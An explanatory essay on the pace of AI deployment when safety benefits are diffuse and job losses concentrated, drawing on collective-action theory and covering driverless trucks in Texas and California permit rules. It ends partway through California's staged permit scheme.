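# How Fast to Deploy AI When Safety Gains Are Spread Widely and Job Losses Are Not

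## What firms and regulators weigh when they set the speed of a rollout

Pacing means deciding how fast, where and under what conditions to put a working technology to use. Once a truck can drive itself between two cities, or a program can mark suspicious spots on a scan, somebody has to choose whether to put ten or ten thousand into service this year. Companies make much of that choice, and regulators, hospitals and trade unions make some of it. With artificial intelligence (AI), the choice has become disputed in several fields because the technology promises fewer deaths or better service to a large public but takes work from a much smaller group.

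When a driverless truck avoids a fatal crash that a tired human driver would have caused, nobody knows which motorist it saved, including the motorist. The benefit is a statistical gain, visible only as fewer deaths per million miles. The truck driver who lost a job to the same machine is an identifiable person with a name, a family and perhaps a union that will talk to reporters. The gain is also diffuse, making everyone on the road slightly safer, while the loss is concentrated on a few people and falls on them heavily.

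### Statistical and identified lives

In his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the death of a known person from a small rise in deaths across a population. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with his example. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will send large numbers of small donations. If the same strangers hear that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will decline and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount, few will give money. Schelling thought that the death of a named person brings in guilt, awe and responsibility, and that nobody can treat preventing it as an ordinary purchase.

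Schelling saw an opening for economists in small changes in risk, which are easier to value, as Banzhaf recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (2013). Suppose cleaner air in a city of one million people lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The city can expect two fewer deaths, but each resident can sensibly say what their own small reduction in risk is worth in money. Governments use such trade-offs to derive the value of a statistical life, the sum they use to value one prevented death.

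In 1950, before Schelling took up the problem, the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, finished a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. Its analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find which would do the most damage for a fixed budget of dollars and fissile material. They had no figure for the value of aircrew lives, so they gave those lives a weight of zero, and the calculation favoured large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Edward Barlow, who led RAND's next big study, warned that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot yet quantify. Anyone who sets the pace of a rollout can make the same mistake by leaving out either the earnings drivers lose or the people who die during a delay.

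### How much the named person really weighs

Researchers call people's stronger response to a known victim the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein of Carnegie Mellon University noticed that identified and statistical victims differ in four ways, and tried to separate the effects of these differences. People know more about an identified victim. An identified victim will certainly die without help, whereas a statistical death is only a probability. People usually decide whether to help an identified victim after the accident, but decide about statistical victims before it. An identified victim is also the entire group at risk, so a rescue saves 100% of that group.

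Their first study gave 127 students and shoppers pairs of scenarios, with each pair built to isolate one of these differences. The pair that tested the last difference compared two road-safety programmes. One would save 25 of the roughly 50,000 people who died on American roads each year, and the other would save all 25 of the people who died each year at a single highway interchange. Of the 86 participants who rated the scenarios separately, 44 scored the interchange programme higher and 13 scored the national programme higher. The other 41 saw the two side by side and could answer "equally important", but 21 still chose the interchange programme and 3 chose the national one. Describing the victim in more detail made no difference. Certainty mattered only to the people who rated the scenarios separately, which suggests that they would not have defended the preference on reflection.

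In the second study, 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport answered similar questions, including one that asked them to imagine running a hospital short of money. In one version, they refuse an expensive experimental treatment that has a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. In the other, they refuse to screen a whole community in which there is a 0.1% chance that any child will be exposed to a fatal dose. A child dies in both versions. People felt more responsible for the child who was refused treatment, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after Jenni and Loewenstein adjusted for each person's general level of concern. An official who delays a safer truck is in the same position as the administrator who refused the screening.

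Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the proportion saved might account for the whole effect, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. In their second study, people gave higher priority to preventing two of four pedestrian deaths than two of 1,700, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also distrusted the proportion as a guide to policy, since anyone can change it by redefining the group. A company that replaces all 200 drivers at one depot eliminates every driving job there but only a tiny fraction of the country's trucking jobs. Both descriptions are accurate, and each side in a dispute will pick the one that suits it.

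Later attempts to repeat this research have gone badly. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Maier and colleagues (2024) re-ran a well-known 2007 experiment on charitable giving and found an effect of zero. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, a less clear-cut entry in the same atlas, covers a 1997 paper on the related idea that a given number of lives seems to matter less as the number at risk grows. It reports that Ziano and colleagues (2021) failed three times to reproduce the paper's first study and found the opposite pattern. So sympathy for the named individual is a shaky explanation for why a rollout goes slowly, though it may still operate in particular cases and surely does in newspapers.

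Jenni and Loewenstein credit the economist W. Kip Viscusi with the point that every victim is eventually identified. If driverless trucks are delayed by a year, the people killed in crashes with human-driven trucks that year will be known by name, but nobody can say which of them would have survived if the trucks had been driverless.

### Who organises and who stays at home

A stronger explanation is that large groups are hard to organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it. A motorist would be slightly safer if regulators approved driverless trucks sooner, but campaigning for this would take an evening and a subscription fee. One more campaigner would not change the outcome, and if the campaign succeeded, the motorist would get the safer road anyway. Every other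 motorist can reason the same way, so millions of people with a common interest may produce no campaign at all. Olson held that this is true even when everyone agrees on the goal, and that large groups organise only if somebody compels their members or offers them something outsiders cannot have.

OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the imbalance between concentrated costs and widely spread benefits with an air-pollution rule. The rule would cost ten companies $8 million each and give each of some 340 million Americans a benefit worth $10. The public would gain $3.4 billion, more than forty times the $80 million cost. The ten companies would still lobby much harder, because each has enough at stake to justify hiring lawyers, while a $10 benefit is too small to cover one person's trip to a hearing.

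In Olson's account, people with a lot to lose do not always organise. Workers are a large group too, and each can leave the organising to others. Olson argued that most unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive. A union that exists to bargain over wages and conditions can also use its staff and dues to fight automation at little extra cost. Where no union exists, a heavy loss may go unopposed. Olson listed migrant farm labourers and white-collar workers among the "forgotten groups" that have no lobby and suffer in silence. Dismissed call-centre workers are as easy to identify as dismissed truck drivers, but they may have no organisation to publicise their case.

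The other organised party is the technology's makers, who gain from a fast rollout. A handful of firms build driverless trucks or medical-imaging software, and each stands to earn a great deal from early approval. Olson thought small industries like these were the easiest groups to organise. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal-products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Makers therefore present some of the arguments that the diffuse public does not make for itself, citing figures on the public's safety gains. But their interests only partly match the public's. A maker earns money on each truck in service whether that truck is much safer than a human driver or only about as safe. It gains little from publicising doubts about the evidence, though one terrible crash could ruin it.

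The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned such considerations into a scheme in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited. As DeLong explains in *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of the book, Wilson sorted policies by how widely their costs and benefits fall:

- Client politics: a few gain and many pay a little. Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a business-school handout, offers spending on rivers and harbours as an instance.
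- Entrepreneurial politics: many gain a little and a few pay heavily, as when a legislature closes a tax loophole.
- Interest group politics: a few gain, a few others pay, and both sides organise.
- Majoritarian politics: costs and benefits both fall on nearly everyone.

The dispute over driverless trucks is much closer to interest group politics than to client or entrepreneurial politics, because manufacturers are on one side and a union is on the other. The motorists whose lives are at stake take no part. If manufacturers are left out of the analysis, a rule that keeps the trucks off the road looks like client politics, since drivers keep their wages while everyone else pays slightly more for freight and runs a slightly higher risk. Allowing the trucks then looks like entrepreneurial politics, which ought to be difficult.

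Officials have their own reasons for caution. Wilson was struck by the "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts" of regulatory agencies. DeLong's example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. To an FDA official, a catastrophe is the approval of a drug that maims babies, as thalidomide did, or that turns out to cause cancer even slightly. The deaths of patients waiting for a useful drug to be approved do not count as a catastrophe in the same way, partly because nobody can be sure that the drug would have saved them. Road regulators face a similar situation, because when a driverless truck kills somebody, the victim, the culprit and the official who approved the truck can all be identified.

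### The compensation test

Economists' standard test of whether a change is worth making when some people lose by it comes from Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. A change is efficient if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. In the textbook pollution case, each of the 340 million winners could give up about 24 cents of the $10, which would let the ten companies recover their $80 million and still leave the winners better off. The test does not require the winners to actually pay.

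When applied to the pace of a rollout, the test adds the savings on freight to the value of the deaths and injuries that a faster rollout would prevent, priced with the value of a statistical life. It then subtracts the displacement cost, which is the lasting loss of earnings and health that workers suffer after a layoff. If the balance is positive, delay is wasteful.

The objection to the compensation test is that the winners seldom compensate the losers. A 55-year-old driver with no other trade is not helped by the fact that compensation was possible. Defenders reply that a society which applies the test to thousands of decisions will make most people better off over time, because people who lose from one change will gain from many others. This is a reasonable defence for small losses, but a much weaker one when someone loses an occupation, because slightly cheaper groceries will not make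 up for a lost career within that person's working life.

Olson's argument also helps explain why drivers are so rarely compensated, since millions of motorists cannot easily organize to pay them, just as they cannot easily organize to lobby. Money is more likely to come from a government or from the makers, and makers will pay when somebody can block the rollout. Timing may also matter. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, and found that people compensated losers more readily once they knew who had lost. If that finding holds outside the laboratory, which failed replications of similar work give reason to doubt, a fund for displaced drivers would be hardest to raise before the layoffs, when the drivers still have the most bargaining power.

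### The means of pacing

Staged deployment is a rollout in steps, each wider or less supervised than the last. A gate is a condition the operator must satisfy before taking the next step. Several instruments can serve as gates or limits, and different people control them.

| Means | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Forbids operation until an authority approves it | A state or national regulator |
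| Mileage threshold | Makes the operator log a set distance before moving to the next step | The regulator that writes the permit rules, or the company if it sets its own target |
| Human attendant | Keeps a person in the cab, or a doctor reading the same scan | A regulator, the company or the hospital |
| Geographic limit | Confines the technology to certain roads, cities or clinics | A regulator or the company |
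| Staffing agreement | Fixes a minimum crew or rules out layoffs for a period | Employer and union, by contract |
| The firm's own schedule | Sets launch dates and the number of machines | The company's managers, under pressure from investors, insurers and customers |

The most restrictive of these limits sets the actual pace. A permit for 500 trucks doesn't restrain a company that has built 20, and a company with 5,000 trucks ready can't run them driverless if the state requires a driver in each. The instruments also protect different things. A mileage threshold produces evidence about crashes but does nothing in particular for drivers, while a staffing agreement protects jobs but produces no safety data. A human attendant may serve both purposes, since a person in the cab may catch the machine's errors and also keeps a wage. A union that asks for an attendant on safety grounds may well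 have both in mind.

These questions have become practical in three fields. Driverless trucks could reduce fatal crashes and make freight cheaper, but they threaten long-distance drivers' jobs. In radiology, software that reads mammograms and other medical images could find more cancers with less of a doctor's time, which led some forecasters to expect that radiologists would no longer be needed. In customer service, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through software with little supervision, now handle requests that call-centre staff used to take.

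Unlike the other two uses, AI in customer service offers speed and a lower price but little safety gain. A customer who gets a refund in two minutes instead of forty is better off, but a slower rollout would cause very few deaths, if any. A fast rollout is therefore justified only if the savings and convenience alone outweigh the job losses.

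## Driverless trucks in Texas: a company sets its own pace

In the spring of 2025 Aurora Innovation, a self-driving company based in Pittsburgh, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in a driverless truck. No official chose the date, since Texas had allowed driverless vehicles from 2017 and had not assigned any agency to judge whether they were ready. A 2025 law requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department from 2026 on, but a company gets it largely by certifying that its own vehicles meet a list of conditions. California, by contrast, requires companies to log a set number of test miles before each new stage. In Texas, Aurora therefore set most of its own requirements for moving ahead, and one of its suppliers set another.

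### From one truck to a fleet

Aurora makes the Aurora Driver, which consists of software, computers and sensors that fit into other manufacturers' trucks. For years before the launch, Aurora moved customers' goods in trucks that steered themselves with a trained operator at the wheel. According to Particle.news' *Aurora Innovation Launches First Driverless Freight Trucking Service in the U.S*, the company had driven more than three million autonomous miles when it decided it was ready. By then, the first driverless service had covered 1,200 miles, about five one-way trips between the two cities.

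The first truck drove only by day and in fair weather. Aurora then expanded the roads, hours and weather in which the system may drive, usually by running with a human operator first. By July 2025 it had three trucks on the route and had cleared them for night driving. In the *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management called this gradual expansion a "crawl, walk, run approach". Night driving matters commercially because a driverless truck can keep hauling freight while a lone driver takes the long rest that federal rules require after 11 hours of driving.

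Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that in October the company had five driverless trucks and planned to have ten by the end of the year. That month it also opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, about as far as one person may legally drive in a shift. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported that its trucks had just passed 100,000 driverless miles. They could not yet run driverless in rain or heavy wind, which required a software release that Aurora expected in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. By that January, the trucks had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

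New routes then came faster. Aurora cleared Dallas–Laredo in both directions within six weeks of its first supervised run there, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The system's skills may carry over well from one Texas interstate to another, as the company maintains, or the company may have required less evidence for later routes. The number of routes isn't enough to tell which. Aurora reported 12 routes in May, but Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports 10 driverless routes in July. The difference is probably the two directions of Dallas–Oklahoma City, where a human was still supervising in the spring.

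In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of its equipment on International LT trucks, again starting between Dallas and Houston. It also began hauling sand for oil drilling between a customer's site in Midland and a mine in Monahans, a route that includes the roads to and from the customer's gate as well as the interstate. Aurora was still testing weigh-station stops and refuelling under supervision.

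### The observer in the front seat

A couple of weeks after the 2025 launch, PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put people back in the cabs. Aurora told investors that PACCAR made the request because its base vehicle contained certain prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said at the time that the trucks didn't need an observer to operate safely, but the company agreed. The observer sat in the front seat and did not drive.

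PACCAR never withdrew its request for an observer. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that in July 2026 PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, still said the company had no plan yet to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Aurora removed the observer only because it changed trucks. It bought tractors from International and paid Roush Industries to fit them with its equipment, and these trucks now run with an empty driver's seat. Volvo plans to start driverless runs with its own factory-built model in the first quarter of 2027.

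So the truck maker held Aurora back for over a year on PACCAR vehicles, something no Texas official had done. PACCAR's incentives differ from Aurora's because it sells many ordinary trucks and gains little from having a few dozen driverless ones on the road early, while a fatal crash would involve a truck with its badge.

Aurora (2026) reported on its July 2026 earnings call that its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, with no collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver. Almost all of those miles came after PACCAR's request and before the new fleet's launch, so most had an observer aboard. If the observers never touched the controls, the miles are good evidence about the software. They are weaker evidence about trucks with nobody aboard to notice a burning smell or a shifting load.

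### Targets and money

Urmson told analysts in July that 25 trucks were operating, a handful of them the new Internationals, and that Aurora expected 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September. The target for the end of December is 200, so almost all the growth has to come in the last quarter. Roush was due to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, according to the results Aurora (2026) released on the day of the call. That is about 83 a month, so the target is attainable if the factory reached that rate on time and maintained it. The schedule leaves little time to pause and study how the first 50 behave.

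Aurora has a financial reason to hurry. It took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. It held nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for roughly a year and a half at its expected spending of $190–220 million a quarter. It estimates that 200 trucks would bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, so delaying the whole fleet by a month would cost nearly $7 million in revenue. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a customer since the launch, has signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 trucks, with deliveries to begin in 2027. Aurora expected to turn the memorandum into a binding contract later in 2026.

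None of this proves that Aurora has cut corners. Its mileage grew slowly in the first half of 2026, from 370,000 in April to 440,000 at the end of June, while it waited for the new trucks. But the people who decide when deployment can go ahead also have to raise the money. Investors see a missed target immediately, while a slightly higher risk of a fatal crash could stay hidden for years.

### Kodiak's route through the oil fields

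Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival on this route, started where there was little other traffic. By the start of 2025, it had delivered two driverless trucks to Atlas Energy Solutions. Atlas owns the trucks and runs them on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*. The fleet had grown to 10 by the end of September 2025. Kodiak (2026) reported 35 at the end of June 2026, all with no human in the cab. Atlas has committed to 100.

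Kodiak was able to remove the human from its trucks early by running them on private roads. There it can learn how the trucks handle breakdowns, weather and long hours at little risk to the public. For the same reason, it learns little about merging with traffic at 70 miles an hour, and the trucks make no motorist safer. Kodiak has followed Aurora's path on the highway. By late September 2026 its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run on Interstate 45 without the observer taking control, and it planned to remove the observer by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

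### How a safety case works

Both companies say they use a safety case to decide when the human leaves the cab. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries used the method long before self-driving car companies did. Engineers write down the claim they want to establish, break it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keep dividing until a test, calculation or document can support each one.

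The top claim in the framework that Aurora has published is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims sit under it:

- Proficient: the vehicle drives safely when everything is working.
- Fail-safe: it stays safe when a component breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company finds safety problems and corrects them.
- Resilient: the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and with events that nobody can prevent.
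- Trustworthy: the organisation running it deserves confidence.

A burst tyre falls under "fail-safe". A lower-level claim might be that a truck losing a front tyre at 65 miles an hour stays in its lane and stops on the shoulder. Engineers could support this with staged blowouts on a test track, simulations at other speeds and loads, and checks that a backup steering motor takes over if the first one fails. Another claim has to cover what happens next, since nobody is there to change the wheel. Aurora sends a member of staff, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Urmson said the testing behind the 2025 launch involved nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

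A safety case covers only the use it describes, so a company has to extend it when the truck, the road or the weather changes. Aurora repeated the process for the International truck and the new hardware before running them with nobody at the wheel, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Safety cases are therefore well suited to deciding when each stage of a deployment can begin.

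Kodiak also decides when its safety case is complete. It publishes a progress figure, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which is the share of claims and supporting evidence in its long-haul safety case that Kodiak considers materially complete. The figure rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). At that rate the last seven points would take until about late January 2027, yet Kodiak expected to finish and launch before the end of December. Its founder, Don Burnette, said that the remaining work was identified and scheduled. If so, the last claims may go quickly. But the figure measures how much of a list of paperwork and testing is finished, not how safe the truck is, and a hazard that nobody thought to put on the list doesn't lower it.

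Outside checks on these companies are weak. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, calls for independent assessment of a company's safety case, but it is voluntary. Neither federal nor Texas law makes a company submit its safety case for approval before launch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes and can force a recall, but both powers apply mainly after something has gone wrong. Kodiak has a high score from Nauto, a company that rates fleets' driving, according to Yahoo Finance's *Kodiak AI Inc (KDK) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Highlights* (2025). The score is useful, but it does not audit the argument about burst tyres. The most consequential outside check on either company was the objection from PACCAR, a business partner that could refuse to cooperate.

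### Warning triangles and a flashing light

One federal rule did require a human, though it was written for another purpose. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, its driver has ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided road they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the vehicle. A truck with nobody in it can't do this. Aurora and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that beacons would be at least as safe. Aurora went to court, and in October 2025 the agency gave it a temporary waiver.

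The labour writer Benjamin Y. Fong (2026) reports in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that the Department of Transportation has since allowed autonomous trucking companies to use cab-mounted beacons. Under the old rule, a fully compliant truck needed a person aboard or very close by. The rule was not the only obstacle, as PACCAR's observers show, though IMAMS Technology, a company in the field, had called it the "one thing standing in" the way of truly driverless trucks.

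Replacing warning triangles with flashing beacons has both safety benefits and drawbacks. A beacon starts flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along a live interstate at night carrying triangles. But the beacon is on the truck, while the farthest triangle warns drivers 200 feet earlier, which matters most on a bend or over a hill. The right way to compare them is an experiment that records when ordinary motorists slow down or change lanes as they approach stopped trucks with each device. The results would apply to every stopped truck, including those with drivers.

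### How many miles it takes to show that trucks are safer

All this evidence concerns parts of the driving task. The gain that justifies a fast rollout is fewer deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to demonstrate such a reduction.

Suppose human drivers cause F deaths per mile. A machine with the same rate has a chance of 1 − F of getting through any one mile without a death, and a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of getting through n miles. Because F is tiny, that is almost exactly e^(−Fn). Someone who wants confidence C that the machine is better than F needs a deathless run so long that a machine no better than humans would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for the distance gives:

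n = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers of all vehicles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Large trucks have a higher death rate. Their crashes kill between 5,000 and 5,500 people a year in the United States over roughly 330 billion miles of driving, or about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula gives 187 million miles. Aurora had driven 440,000, about one four-hundredth of that. An average human-driven fleet would have had a 99.3% chance of killing nobody over the same distance, and a system ten times as deadly would have had a 93% chance. Aurora's record of no deaths is therefore consistent with its trucks being much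 safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

Mileage would rise quickly if the fleet grew. Aurora said in May that the trucks it was running for Werner, a large haulier, were on course to drive more than 225,000 miles a year each. At that rate, 200 trucks would cover 45 million miles a year.

| What the trucks would have to show, at 95% confidence | Truck miles needed | Time for 200 trucks |
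|---|---|---|
| Death rate below the human average, with no deaths | 187 million | About 4 years |
| Death rate below the human average, with one death | 296 million | About 6.5 years |
| Death rate known to within 20% either way | 6 billion | About 130 years |

The test in the first row is stricter than it looks. A truck twice as safe as the average would still be involved in an average of 1.5 deaths over 187 million miles, because the count includes people killed when someone else drives into the truck. It would have only about a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a regulator who required no deaths would reject it nearly four times out of five.

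Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before deployment. This makes pacing difficult, because only a large fleet can produce the evidence that would justify a large fleet. Less severe crashes can provide some of that evidence sooner because they are much more common. At the injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, a fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matched human drivers on that measure, about a month's work for 200 trucks. A company could hold at 200 trucks until it had compared several months of injuries, hard braking and near misses with those of human drivers on the same interstates. This assumes that a system that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones. For human drivers the two have somewhat different causes, and a machine could fail in its own way, handling ordinary traffic well but misreading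 an overturned trailer at night.

Aurora had driven 5.3 million commercial miles by April 2026, more than ten times its driverless total. Most of those miles were supervised, so they can help show how safe its system is only if the company counts the times the operator stepped in and works out what would have happened otherwise. Aurora's headline figure covers only "Aurora Driver-attributed" collisions, those for which the company holds its own system responsible. National truck figures count every death in a crash involving a truck, whoever caused it, so the two can't be compared directly.

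### What robotaxis in cities can show about trucks

Much better data are available on Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For the human comparison, they used police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, excluded freeways, adjusted for where in each city the robotaxis drive, and corrected for minor injuries not reported to the police. They counted all of Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault.

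Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, although the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96% and injury crashes involving pedestrians by 92%. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the study's 11 crash types. In a later company update, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

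Waymo wrote the comparison and chose the benchmarks. A different adjustment for where the cars drive would change the results, but the change would have to be large to cancel a gap of 80 or 90%. On deaths alone, 127 million miles is less than half of the 275 million that the formula requires for cars.

The result supports one general claim that applies to trucks, that software with no human at the wheel can drive in mixed traffic, on a large scale, with far fewer injuries than people cause. Truck makers could also copy the study's method, which is to compare crashes on the same roads, use the same definition of a crash and count crashes regardless of blame. The percentages don't carry over to trucks, because many of the crashes robotaxis avoid are at junctions or with pedestrians, and an interstate has few of either. An 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles an hour also has over 50 times the energy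 of a 5,000-pound car at 35, and needs more than 500 feet to stop. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can often stop in the street and only inconvenience people, but a truck that stops in a lane of Interstate 45 may cause a death. Aurora's software is also different from Waymo's, and Waymo put its own trucking programme aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

Speed and weight also explain why Aurora advertises its sensors. Its new lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has a range of one kilometre. Aurora says this can give the system more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed, a "superhuman standard for safety". A truck travelling at about 65 miles an hour would take that long to cover a kilometre. Seeing an obstacle early helps only if the software also recognises it and chooses well, and Aurora has to rely on the rest of its safety case to show that it does.

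### Safety as a question of working conditions

Fong accepts that companies, which combine radar, lidar and cameras, have solved much of the technical problem. The remaining difficulty is rare situations far outside normal driving. But Fong objects to treating road safety as a technical contest between a machine and a human driver. American trucking has a miserable safety record, Fong writes, partly because many small carriers routinely break the most basic rules of the road. In Fong's view, regulation backed by social investment is what makes roads safe. Fong also sees the present driver shortage, which has pushed wages up, as a large opportunity for truckers to organise, and doubts that automation will arrive fast enough to spoil it.

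If the average truck is dangerous because exhausted people drive badly maintained vehicles for companies that nobody inspects, then enforcing existing law could prevent some of the same deaths as automation. Each death avoided that way lowers F, the human rate used as the benchmark in every calculation above, and so reduces the gain from replacing the driver. But as long as better regulation is only a proposal, driverless trucks would still compete with the trucking industry as it is. Fong's remedy also faces the obstacle that Olson described, since the motorists who would benefit from stricter inspections have no lobby.

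The companies answer that their trucks already drive better than people, who can get tired or drunk, and that automation will also improve working lives. Richard Stocking, who runs Hirschbach, says the Aurora Driver will take the longer, less desirable routes and give the company's drivers more flexibility. McLane, a food distributor, says its drivers will keep the last miles to the customer. Aurora has started a program, Aurora Works, to train people for new jobs in autonomous trucking. These are statements of intent from firms that gain from the rollout, and none commits a company to keeping a particular number of drivers. The number of drivers who would lose their jobs has to be estimated separately from the safety gains.

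Fong's argument also applies to driverless trucks, because their brakes, tyres and sensors still need maintenance. For now Aurora largely runs its own small fleet, with engineers close by and a strong incentive to maintain each truck well. From 2027 it plans to sell trucks to carriers, who will own and operate them and pay for the Aurora Driver as a service. Hundreds of trucks would then depend on how well the carriers maintain them, which a clean record from Aurora's own fleet wouldn't show.

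## Driverless trucks in California: a permit system that measures safety

While Aurora and Kodiak added miles in Texas, California banned heavy automated trucks from its public roads. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban and created a series of permits that companies earn by driving set distances and explaining why their systems are safe. None of the permit conditions concerns jobs. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, had backed two bills to keep a human in the cab, but the governor vetoed both after the legislature passed them.

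### A ban that sent testing elsewhere

The DMV's authority comes from a 2012 law that required it to write rules for the safe operation of automated vehicles. The department allowed testing with a driver at the wheel in 2014, and in April 2018 it allowed testing and commercial service without one. The 2018 rules excluded vehicles above 10,000 pounds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The limit refers to a vehicle's maximum loaded weight, so it excluded many box trucks as well as 80,000-pound tractor-trailers.

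In its formal proposal to end the ban, California DMV (2025) noted that by 2025 no other state had an explicit ban of this kind. Companies were testing heavy trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. The ban therefore delayed driverless freight in California much more than it delayed the technology. Motorists in Texas bore whatever risk the early trucks posed, and California could later use the results.

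### Two bills and two vetoes

Assembly Bill 316, which the legislature passed in September 2023, would have required a human safety driver in heavy automated trucks for at least five years. *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the Teamsters sponsored the bill and road-safety groups supported it, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Supporters cited safety and jobs, and opponents cited business growth and technological progress. No organised group seems to have argued that the trucks might save lives, though that possibility is the public's largest stake in the matter.

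Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that existing rules "presently and sufficiently" governed the technology and that the bill was "not needed at this time". He offered a consultation on jobs, in which the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency was to meet interested groups in 2024 and recommend ways to limit the effect on employment.

In 2023 existing rules already banned every truck the bill covered, so the veto had no immediate effect on drivers. It would matter once the DMV lifted the ban, which the department could do without the legislature's approval.

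In 2024, Assembly Bill 2286 would again have required a human on board. It would also have made the DMV consult the labour agency about the displacement of workers. Newsom vetoed it too.

The labour recommendations promised in 2023 had no visible effect on the rules that followed. In its 2025 proposal, the DMV said it had prepared the rules through two workshops in 2023 that included labour groups, two roundtables with first responders, and a round of comments on a draft in autumn 2024. That account mentions nothing from the labour agency, and the permit conditions include no retraining, notice period or compensation for drivers.

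The vetoes also left the decision to the DMV. The 2012 law told the department to judge safe operation, so it has a weak basis for refusing a safe truck a permit over job losses. The legislature could weigh jobs, and had done so in both vetoed bills. After the DMV adopted its rules in April 2026, the Teamsters (2026) complained that a change this sweeping belonged in the legislature, "out in the open". The opposing view is that elected officials did settle the question, since vetoes are part of lawmaking and the legislature overrode neither one.

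By then driverless trucks had become an issue in the race to succeed Newsom. Union leaders were pressing Democratic candidates to change course, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks*.

### From a test driver to an empty cab

The new rules divide the rollout into stages, each with requirements to meet before the next can begin. The mileage requirement for heavy trucks is ten times that for cars and other light vehicles.

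| Permit | Who is in the truck | Miles needed to apply for the next permit | Of which in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, ready to take over | 500,000 | At least 100,000 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody who has to drive | 500,000 | At least 100,000 |
| Deployment | Nobody who has to drive | None | None |

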